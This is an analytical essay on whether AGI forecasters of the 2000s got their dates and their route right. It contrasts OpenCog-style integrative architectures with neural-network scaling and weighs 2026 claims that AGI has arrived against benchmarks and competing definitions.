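# Do the AGI forecasters of the 2000s deserve credit for their dates?

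## The AGI movement of the 2000s and the route AI took

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a human can, though definitions vary, and the choice of definition affects how one scores a forecast. From the early 2000s a small group of researchers organised under that name, with their own books, workshops and conferences, and many of them predicted human-level machines within a few decades. Most expected to build them by combining many designed components into one system. AI advanced enormously over the next twenty years, but mainly because companies and universities trained ever larger neural networks, which learn their abilities from data. The movement's dates now look plausible to many people, but combining designed components has not produced the results most of its members expected.

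### Who the movement were

AI began in the 1950s with the aim of building a thinking machine. The problem proved harder than the founders expected, and by the 1980s most researchers had turned to what the AGI movement would call narrow AI, or programs for one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that launched the name, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) complained that people had come to treat the original aim rather like a perpetual motion machine. They argued that physics rules out perpetual motion but not thinking machines, so building one was an engineering problem, though a very hard one.

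Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had run an AI company called Webmind in the late 1990s, did much of the organising. The name came about almost by accident. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that the book's working title around 2002 was "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind and made a forecast of his own on different grounds, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked its opposite, "weak AI", as an insult to people who had built good narrow systems, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. (Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a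 researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.)

The computer scientist Pei Wang, another founding member, keeps a history of the field online. Wang (2007) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence* that about 40 researchers attended the first workshop in 2006, and that the annual conferences began in 2008 and the journal in 2009. The members set up their own venues because mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook. They called a machine "general" if it had the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience, even if it could not already solve every problem.

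The movement's researchers disagreed about how to build an AGI. Pei Wang's system, NARS, which he began in 1983, used a single logic throughout and rested on the principle that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Peter Voss was building a system from several cooperating neural-network algorithms. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve small neural circuits and combine them into an artificial brain. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber started from mathematical definitions of ideal behaviour that no real computer could achieve, and Schmidhuber worked on practical approximations. Neural networks were therefore part of the movement from the beginning, though they were not its leading approach.

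Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that, with so many incompatible designs in one book, a good share of the contributors had to be wrong about something important. They gave their own approach an excellent chance, but allowed that AGI might arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here". They deserve recognition for acknowledging this in print rather than assuming that AGI depended on their own route.

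### Novamente and OpenCog

Their own approach was to build an integrative cognitive architecture, a system designed to produce general intelligence by combining separate modules for jobs such as logic, memory, learning and planning. Goertzel and a changing group of colleagues built a series of these. Webmind consisted of a huge number of small autonomous programs and ran too slowly. From 2001 they replaced it with the more compact Novamente. The open-source OpenCog followed, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete rewrite that keeps the same core theory.

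Novamente stores all its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms. A node can stand for a thing, a concept or a small program. A link stands for a relation and can join more than two nodes, so the network is a hypergraph. For example, an "inheritance" link from the node for New York to the node for megalopolis records that New York is a very large city. Every Atom also has two sets of numbers. The truth value holds a probability and a measure of the evidence behind it. The attention value determines how much processor time the Atom gets and whether it stays in working memory or goes to disk.

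Programs called MindAgents take turns working on this store. One derives new logical links from old ones using probability formulas. Another repeatedly mutates small programs and keeps those that best predict which things belong to a category. A third groups similar concepts and creates a new node for the group, and a fourth shifts attention towards whatever has recently proved useful. OpenCog kept this division of work and named the main modules Probabilistic Logic Networks (reasoning), MOSES (evolving programs) and ECAN (attention). Goertzel and Pennachin estimated that about two thirds of Novamente came from existing narrow AI.

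Narrow methods had each failed to produce general ability, so there was reason to doubt that a collection of them would succeed. The designers agreed that simply combining the methods would fail. They distinguished loose integration, in which each method runs in its own module and passes finished results to the others, from tight integration, in which all the methods work at the same time on the same data and adjust one another's settings as they go. They believed that only tight integration could lead to AGI.

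The theory behind this belief is "cognitive synergy". In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) argued that a mind needs several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and experiences, and that each kind needs its own process for creating new knowledge. Any of these processes working alone soon faces a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to search them all. A reasoning program with a million facts, for example, cannot try every chain of ten. The processes must therefore help one another avoid these explosions.

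Novamente's own examples show how one process might help another that is stuck. The system may hold a vague link recording only that "New York" and "immigration" tend to appear together. The link is nearly worthless as logic, but it can direct the reasoning process to a connection worth examining, and that process may then establish something more precise, for instance that many people who live in New York are immigrants. Similarly, once the clustering process has made a node for a group of concepts, the reasoning process can handle the whole group in one step. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, later put the idea in mathematical terms. He defined when a process counts as "stuck" and expressed synergy as an inequality, roughly that a detour through a second process must take less effort than continuing alone.

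The idea is reasonable, and Goertzel offered it as a candidate principle, but there was little evidence that it worked at scale. In 2009, the existing part of OpenCog controlled virtual pets in online worlds and drew conclusions from relations extracted from text. In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin had estimated that finishing Novamente's implementation would take one to two years, after which people would teach it through conversation and practical work. The processes they still had to build included the more advanced kind of reasoning and the execution of learned procedures. They said the really hard part, tuning the processes to work together, was also still ahead.

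### Deep learning and scaling

The method that did produce the advances of the 2010s and 2020s has much less visible structure. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. At first the weights are random and the output is rubbish. Training improves them. A program measures the error *L* between the output and the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight *w*, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

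*w* (new) = *w* (old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough steps on enough examples, the network does the task, though nobody has written rules for doing it. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

Researchers had known the basic method of deep learning since the 1980s. The 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, changed most minds about it. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network of eight layers and about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two graphics cards. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The Toronto team had some new tricks, but much of its success came from having far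 more data and far faster chips than anyone had in the 1980s. Within a few years deep learning dominated image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

Language came next. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that handles all the words of a passage in parallel and so suits very large training runs. A large language model is a transformer that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the prediction error of such models falls as they grow. With model size and data in proportion, the error followed a smooth curve in the computation *C* used for training:

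*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate in advance what a bigger model would gain, and the small reductions in error brought large changes in what the models could do. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although its developers had trained it only to continue text. Improving a network by making it larger and training it with more data and computation is called scaling.

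Today's models add a good deal to that base. After the first stage of training, developers train them further on human judgements of their answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Better methods have also steadily reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. The finished products also include software outside the network. In the podcast interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that current systems already combine language models with external memory, code interpreters and programs that verify proofs. He counts this as a partial move toward his approach, so the claim that AI took a different route needs some qualification.

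The two routes differ in how the system gets its specialised parts. Novamente's designers chose the kinds of node and link, the list of processes and the rules by which those processes share the processor, and left learning to fill in the rest. Language model developers choose a fairly uniform network, a training goal and a body of data, and any specialised machinery forms during training. Both routes rely on learning, since Novamente's designers also expected their system to acquire most of its knowledge from data and from human teachers. Hardware matters to both as well. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that computers were only then becoming powerful enough for AGI, though they insisted that the right design mattered most.

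OpenCog could therefore advance only as fast as a small team could finish and tune a complicated design. Scaling also needed researchers, but much of its progress came from things money could buy, above all chips.

In 1994 Goertzel wrote a program called Antimagicians with very little built-in structure, hoping that the organisation of a mind would emerge in it through experience. It did not, and he moved to designs with more structure from the start. In the Hyperon paper, he recalled wondering whether the approach behind his experiments of the early 1990s was wrong or the systems were too small. He had no way to find out on the hardware of the time.

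### A survey that asked for both the date and the route

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the movement's second annual conference. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and 17 of the 21 were actively working on AI. The survey is unusually useful here because the same people answered questions about both when and how human-level AI would come.

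For dates, the questionnaire named four milestones: passing a Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation; doing the work of a third-grade schoolchild; doing science worthy of a Nobel prize; and surpassing humans altogether. Respondents gave a best guess for each, along with the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident of it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the medians for the Turing test:

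| Chance that AI has passed a Turing test | Median year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 |

Read as a single forecast, the three medians put 40% of the probability between 2020 and 2040, another 40% between 2040 and 2075, and 10% after 2075 or never. Summarizing this wide forecast as "the AGI researchers said 2040" makes it sound much more precise than it was.

A date for passing the Turing test is only a rough stand-in for a date for AGI. Some respondents asked which version of the test the researchers meant, and the researchers steered them towards an hour of conversation, since a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes. Respondents also disagreed about how hard the test would be. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), the researchers' popular account of the results, quotes one who thought Nobel-level science would be easier, because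 a machine passing as human must also hide its superior abilities.

Respondents then said what kind of software they expected the first AGIs to use. They could pick one of seven single techniques, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large store of hand-entered facts, or an integrative design that mixed several techniques. A strong majority thought integrative designs more promising. No single technique, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory came out slightly ahead. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the fuller academic write-up, reports the same majority. The sample was tiny, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably selected for optimism about dates. One of the three authors was also the best-known advocate of integrative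 designs. The category was broad enough that a system containing a neural network could qualify.

The authors also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received massive new funding. The figure was $100 billion in most copies of the questionnaire and, because of a typing error, $1 billion in some. Respondents moved their dates by only a few years, which looks odd in hindsight. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several feared that so much money would slow the work down. That view fits the integrative route well but is a poor fit for scaling. It is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's own talks at the time, in which he promised human-level AGI within ten years "if we really, really try". He later told Shapira that the world began trying only after ChatGPT appeared.

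The movement's dates stood out among academics. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked researchers, mostly outside the AGI movement, when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. That is a higher bar than passing a Turing test, but these researchers clearly expected slower progress than the movement did. On the other hand, when the entrepreneur Bruce Klein put a similar question to the public online in 2007, most of the 888 people who replied expected AI to surpass human intelligence within half a century. Probably few of them had a cognitive architecture in mind. Perhaps the specialists' dates did not depend much on their architectures either, in which case the failure of that route would count little against the dates. Or perhaps the dates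 did depend on the architectures and have held up by luck, in which case it is unclear how much credit they deserve.

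## Whether the forecast decade was right

Forecasters can get credit for a date only if AGI arrived by then, and for many of the movement's forecasts it is too early to tell. Some dates have passed without AGI, so those forecasts failed. Others are still in the future and remain unsettled, however likely they now look. People who say the AGI researchers got the decade right usually mean that dates in the late 2020s look plausible, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI has arrived on schedule.

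### Dates that failed and dates still open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who contributed a chapter to the movement's 2007 book, made one of the forecasts that clearly failed. He expected a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, to take off between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The anonymous *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* dates this guess to 2001. Nothing of the kind had happened by 2020, under any definition.

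Goertzel's forecast is harder to score because he promised AGI within ten years only if the world made the effort. The ten years ended in the 2010s without AGI, but by his account the world had not yet begun to try, in which case the forecast was not tested. Counting ten years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would give a date of 2032, but a forecast is hard to prove wrong if its starting point can be chosen afterwards.

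Shane Legg has the best claim to have named the right decade. According to AIgazine, he published a probability curve in 2009 that peaked in the mid-2020s and had an expected value of about 2028. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* reports that he gave an even chance of AGI by 2028 on his blog at the end of 2011 and still held to it more than a decade later. He worked the date out from computing power, without needing a cognitive architecture. The forecast remains open for another two years. Even if 2028 ends without AGI, he gave that outcome a 50% chance.

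The survey at AGI-09 had a median of 2040 for passing a Turing test. Respondents who expected human-level AI in the 2040s should not get credit for predicting the 2020s. If AGI comes in 2027, their best guesses will have been more than a decade too late. So only some of the movement's forecasts fit "the right decade", and those that fit best did not rely on the approach the movement favoured.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

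Several people think AGI has already arrived, ahead of 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the company did not officially call the model AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra, congratulated OpenAI and wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*.

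Neither of them said what he meant by AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had once defined it as an automated system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Brockman pointed instead to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, and said AGI had come in pieces rather than in the single moment he had once expected. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would meet most people's threshold for AGI.

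Huang had used a definition once, in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and he replied that AGI had already arrived. Fortune (2026) called this a very unusual measure. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang had dropped it by September and counted his latest announcement of AGI as his third. No AI has yet built such a company. According to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved its staff's requests for leave without question.

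Both men have a financial interest in the answer, so their word is weak evidence by itself. The results of the following months are better evidence. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and it also covers a wider family of functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the logic (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

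This makes it hard to argue that current AI only repackages what people already know. But the achievement is in one field, which suits AI unusually well because the system can use a computer to check whether each step is right.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures something closer to everyday work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. But most of these tasks involve software, and a worker who fails half the time is not very useful. The Chinese commentary gives Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and only 70 minutes at 80%.

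The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate an AI's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score so far. The top score rose sharply in those thirteen months, but the best system still fell short on more than half the projects. In Anthropic's table, Astra, the model Huang had congratulated OpenAI on, scored about 21%.

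Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had tested GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, by asking it to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He also looks at real interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, and thinks Astra barely moved them. But interest rates are a poor test of whether AGI exists, because a capable system might take many years to change the economy.

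Another objection concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training ends. An employee normally remembers how they solved earlier problems, but a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it remembers only what the software around it saves and supplies again. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman replied that it does not matter whether memory is stored in the weights or in a file of notes, provided the whole system adapts as a person would expect. He said that written notes had worked much better than anyone had reason to hope. His reply is fair in principle, but it depends on how well the notes work in practice. According to the Chinese commentary, the shorthand Astra invents for one task is discarded afterwards, so the model cannot build on it in the next.

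Robotics matters only under some definitions of AGI. A language model cannot cook dinner or fix a boiler, which counts against it if AGI must be able to do all human work. Most of the recent definitions cover only cognitive tasks.

The most sceptical evidence about dates comes from a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel, published in June 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition requires AI to outperform top-tenth professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra and the Riemann proof, so some members might now choose an earlier year. The definition also requires far more than an average worker can do. Still, a median 24 years away fits poorly with the claim that AGI is already here.

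### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs the movement's conference and journal, responded a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by observing that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

Its strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write.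 When OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is one part of intelligence, and that there may never be a single test of general intelligence.

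The Society also collected results that OpenAI had reported for Astra in other areas:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

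Astra has solved nearly all of a very hard mathematics test but failed more than half of the business tasks. Averaging the scores in the table would hide the main fact about Astra, that its abilities are uneven compared with a person's.

The older tests include the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For both, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, because nobody had run the tests on Astra. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Goertzel's Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. The employment test of Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, requires machines to do the jobs that people do for pay.

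The Society also included ten tasks that the critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up. They treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and laughing at the right moments in a film, but also writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do.

Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Society noted that a stronger internal model had found the solution, while Astra had formalised and checked it. Abilities spread over several systems do not show that any one of them is general. They might still count towards a forecast that AI would reach human level somewhere through some combination of programs, which is what Novamente was meant to be.

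The Society concluded that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that Astra's results bear on several proposed components while others remain untested. The Society was cautious despite having some reason to celebrate. If Astra were AGI, the movement could say that its boldest members had been right about the timing when most of the field was wrong.

Two of the movement's pioneers were also unconvinced. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He said it should be more compact than a person, read less and learn better.

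The Riemann proof undercut part of Goertzel's comment two months later. He also leads a rival project, so he has a reason to find language models lacking. Bach's objection is about efficiency, which would be a good reason to prefer a different design but is weaker evidence that the dates were wrong. A machine that needed to read a million times more than a person, but could then do everything a person can, would meet most forecasters' descriptions of AGI.

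Musser also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who thinks AGI arrived long ago and who announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language becomes general. He distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while he considers the first large language models general but not very good. On that definition, a forecast of 2028 was several years too late.

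### One forecast under three tests

Suppose someone in 2009 had written only "human-level AI by 2028". Everyone scoring that forecast in December 2026 would be looking at the same state of AI, but their verdict would depend on which test for human-level AI they used.

In a conversational test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. On this test, human-level AI came three years before the forecast date. The AGI-09 survey's median of 2040, however, was for an hour-long test. Today's models would probably do well on that too, and if so the median was much too late.

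A broad cognitive test is more demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests. It weights ten abilities equally, including reasoning, knowledge, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Models have improved greatly since then, but people still dispute whether they can learn continually, so it is too early to judge the forecast of 2028.

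An employment test is even harder, because jobs involve long projects, unclear instructions and mistakes with serious consequences. The best system now passes two in five projects on the Remote Labor Index.

| Test | Position in December 2026 | Verdict on "human-level AI by 2028" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational: pass for human in a short chat | Met in 2025 | Correct, with three years to spare |
| Broad cognitive: match a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Much of it met; lasting memory in dispute | Open |
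| Employment: do people's paid work as well as they do | 41.3% of freelance projects | Open; 22 years early if the expert panel's median for its stricter test is right |

Even within one kind of test, the result depends heavily on which people the system is compared with. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that AI already beats randomly chosen people at many things, but employers hire specialists. A system might therefore pass easily when compared with the general public and fail when compared with the people who do the work.

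### Which definition should count

A forecast should be judged by its author's own definition of AGI, because the author chose the date with that definition in mind and would normally have given a later date for a harder milestone. Replacing the definition afterwards means scoring a forecast nobody made. Keeping the original definition prevents critics from making the forecast harder to meet and forecasters from making it easier.

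Ray Kurzweil forecast AGI by 2029. In an email that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can, and said that equalling the best human poets was a higher bar. A lack of great poetry in 2029 would therefore not make his forecast wrong. But neither GPT-4.5's success in conversation nor the Riemann proof meets his definition, since "any cognitive task" includes routine tasks too.

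A forecaster who defined AGI as passing the Turing test and got the year right should get credit for forecasting the Turing test, even if it may seem unfair to reward an easy definition. If passing the test turns out to be weak evidence of general ability, the forecaster should get correspondingly little credit for predicting AGI.

Legg's forecast is harder to score because he distinguished "minimal" from full AGI long after he first gave the date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now gives 2028 as his date for minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Unless his earlier writing supports the minimal definition, a fair scorer should report the result under both.

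Many forecasters did not define AGI, and the best substitute is what their own circle meant by the term at the time. For the AGI movement, this is fairly clear. The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book described systems that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones that their creators had not foreseen. Goertzel's 2014 review of the field included a proposal to adopt a pragmatic goal along the lines of Nilsson's employment test. Because the movement's definition included the ability to learn new things from the start, critics who raise continual learning are not adding a new requirement in its case. Requiring a robot that makes coffee would be harder to justify, since much of the movement's work took place in software and virtual worlds.

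If several readings remain possible, the scorer should write them down before looking at the results and give a verdict for each. Otherwise the scorer tends to choose the test that gives the preferred answer. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of doing this, because he helped develop the well-educated-adult definition and then turned to the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. Brockman's offer to let users decide whether Astra is AGI has the opposite fault, because some users will always say yes.

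Forecasters still give dates for AGI without defining it. Lee examined the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions each year, and a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest. "AGI 2027" states no conditions, so that rule can't be applied to it. Many of the dates from the 2000s have the same problem, and the forecasters can't fix it now by choosing whichever test AI happens to have passed.

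## Whether the forecast route was wrong

The complaint that the AGI movement got the route wrong may mean only that the companies that made the progress took a different one. In that case, the movement misjudged what other people would fund, but an integrative architecture might still have worked. A more serious charge is that integrative architectures are worse, so the same money and talent would have achieved less with them. If a forecaster said that scaling could not succeed, later results can refute that claim directly, however good the alternative was.

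### Untried or inferior

Nobody has compared the two routes fairly, since no company has spent billions of dollars on a system like OpenCog. But Goertzel and his colleagues worked on the integrative route for more than twenty years, and in 2007 they thought they were a year or two from finishing Novamente's implementation.

Lack of money only partly excuses OpenCog's weak results. The Toronto group won the ImageNet contest with two graphics cards, and the billions in investment came afterwards. OpenCog had no comparable success on a small budget to show investors. Its designers can reply that cognitive synergy produces little until most of the components work together, so a half-built system would not have impressed anyone. That follows from the theory, but it also means that twenty years of weak results could hardly count against the theory, which is a reason to trust it less.

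Designed systems can be very good value, though. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that tackles ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. AlexNot evolves short programs until some of them reproduce the examples, using hand-written pattern-matchers to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger consider this score comparable to those of the leading entries in the 2025 contest, at less than one five-thousandth of the price. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because the contest used hidden puzzles and anyone can study the public ones.

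Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural network that had won in 2025, and together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The network had won with about 24%, so the combination probably helped, but that score was on a different hidden set, so it is hard to say how much. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and programs. Neural networks have a long record of improving predictably as people spend more on them. AlexNot has no such record, and a program that solves 13% of the puzzles for almost nothing might solve only 15% for a million dollars.

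### Goertzel on scale

In his 2014 review of the field, Goertzel set out his "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that building a system with broad, human-like scope is "qualitatively different" from building one with narrow scope. If he is right, running narrow methods on more processors with more data should produce better narrow AI but never AGI. He still held a version of this view in 2026, when he told Shapira, "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems."

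In 2020, GPT-3 made it hard to defend the claim that training on a narrow task produces only narrow abilities. It was trained to predict the next word, which is a very narrow task, but it gained far broader abilities, whether or not they amounted to general intelligence.

Goertzel gave the interview before OpenAI released Astra. He said that language models were derivative and recombined their training data in a shallow way. A few months later, in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce the Riemann proof and many other results within ten days. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and a stream of results in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. According to the article, human researchers still set the agenda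 and supplied the initial strategies, so Goertzel may still be partly right about creativity. But "shallow" no longer seems a fair description, and the 2014 hypothesis has done badly as a prediction of what scaling could achieve.

### Language models with added parts

The best case for the integrative route is that today's most useful systems are more than language models. A model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent adds a software loop. The loop gives the model a goal, lets it choose an action such as searching the web or running code, carries out the action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next action.

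In 2023, Theodore Sumers and colleagues at Princeton noticed that such agents were starting to resemble an older kind of AI. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* compares them with Soar, an architecture from the 1980s that runs on rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The researchers argued that a language model does a similar job, except that it has learned its rules and applies them with some probability. They proposed describing every agent by its memory, its possible actions and how it chooses among them. They divided memory into a working memory for the current task and longer-term stores for experiences, facts and skills.

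One example Sumers and colleagues gave was Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The model wrote a small program for each new skill, and Voyager tried it in the game and saved it in a library if it worked. Goertzel's 2009 theory had divided memory in much the same way as Sumers and colleagues did. They may not have drawn on his work, since both took the division from cognitive psychology, but engineers who started from language models did end up with several of the parts he had said they would need.

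Goertzel's own group now builds agents in this way. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, wrote OmegaClaw as an improved version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* describes the parts:

| Part of OmegaClaw | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Converses, selects skills and decides when to use the logic engines | Ordinary large language models |
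| Control loop, about 200 lines | Receives messages and carries out the chosen actions | OpenClaw-style agents |
| Three levels of memory | Hold the current task, past material and a network of linked knowledge | The third level is OpenCog's Atomspace |
| Non-Axiomatic Logic | Draws conclusions from uncertain and incomplete evidence | Pei Wang's NARS |
| Probabilistic Logic Networks | Reasons with probabilities | OpenCog |

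Two logics from rival designs of the 2000s therefore run in the same program, much as an advocate of integration would have hoped. But a language model in the middle controls when each one runs.

Mathematics provides a better example of parts that need each other. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests possible next steps, and Lean either rejects each one or returns what is still left to prove. A search program follows the promising branches, and DeepMind trains the network further on the proofs that succeed. Lean keeps the network from building on its mistakes, while the network narrows down what would otherwise be far too many possible steps to search.

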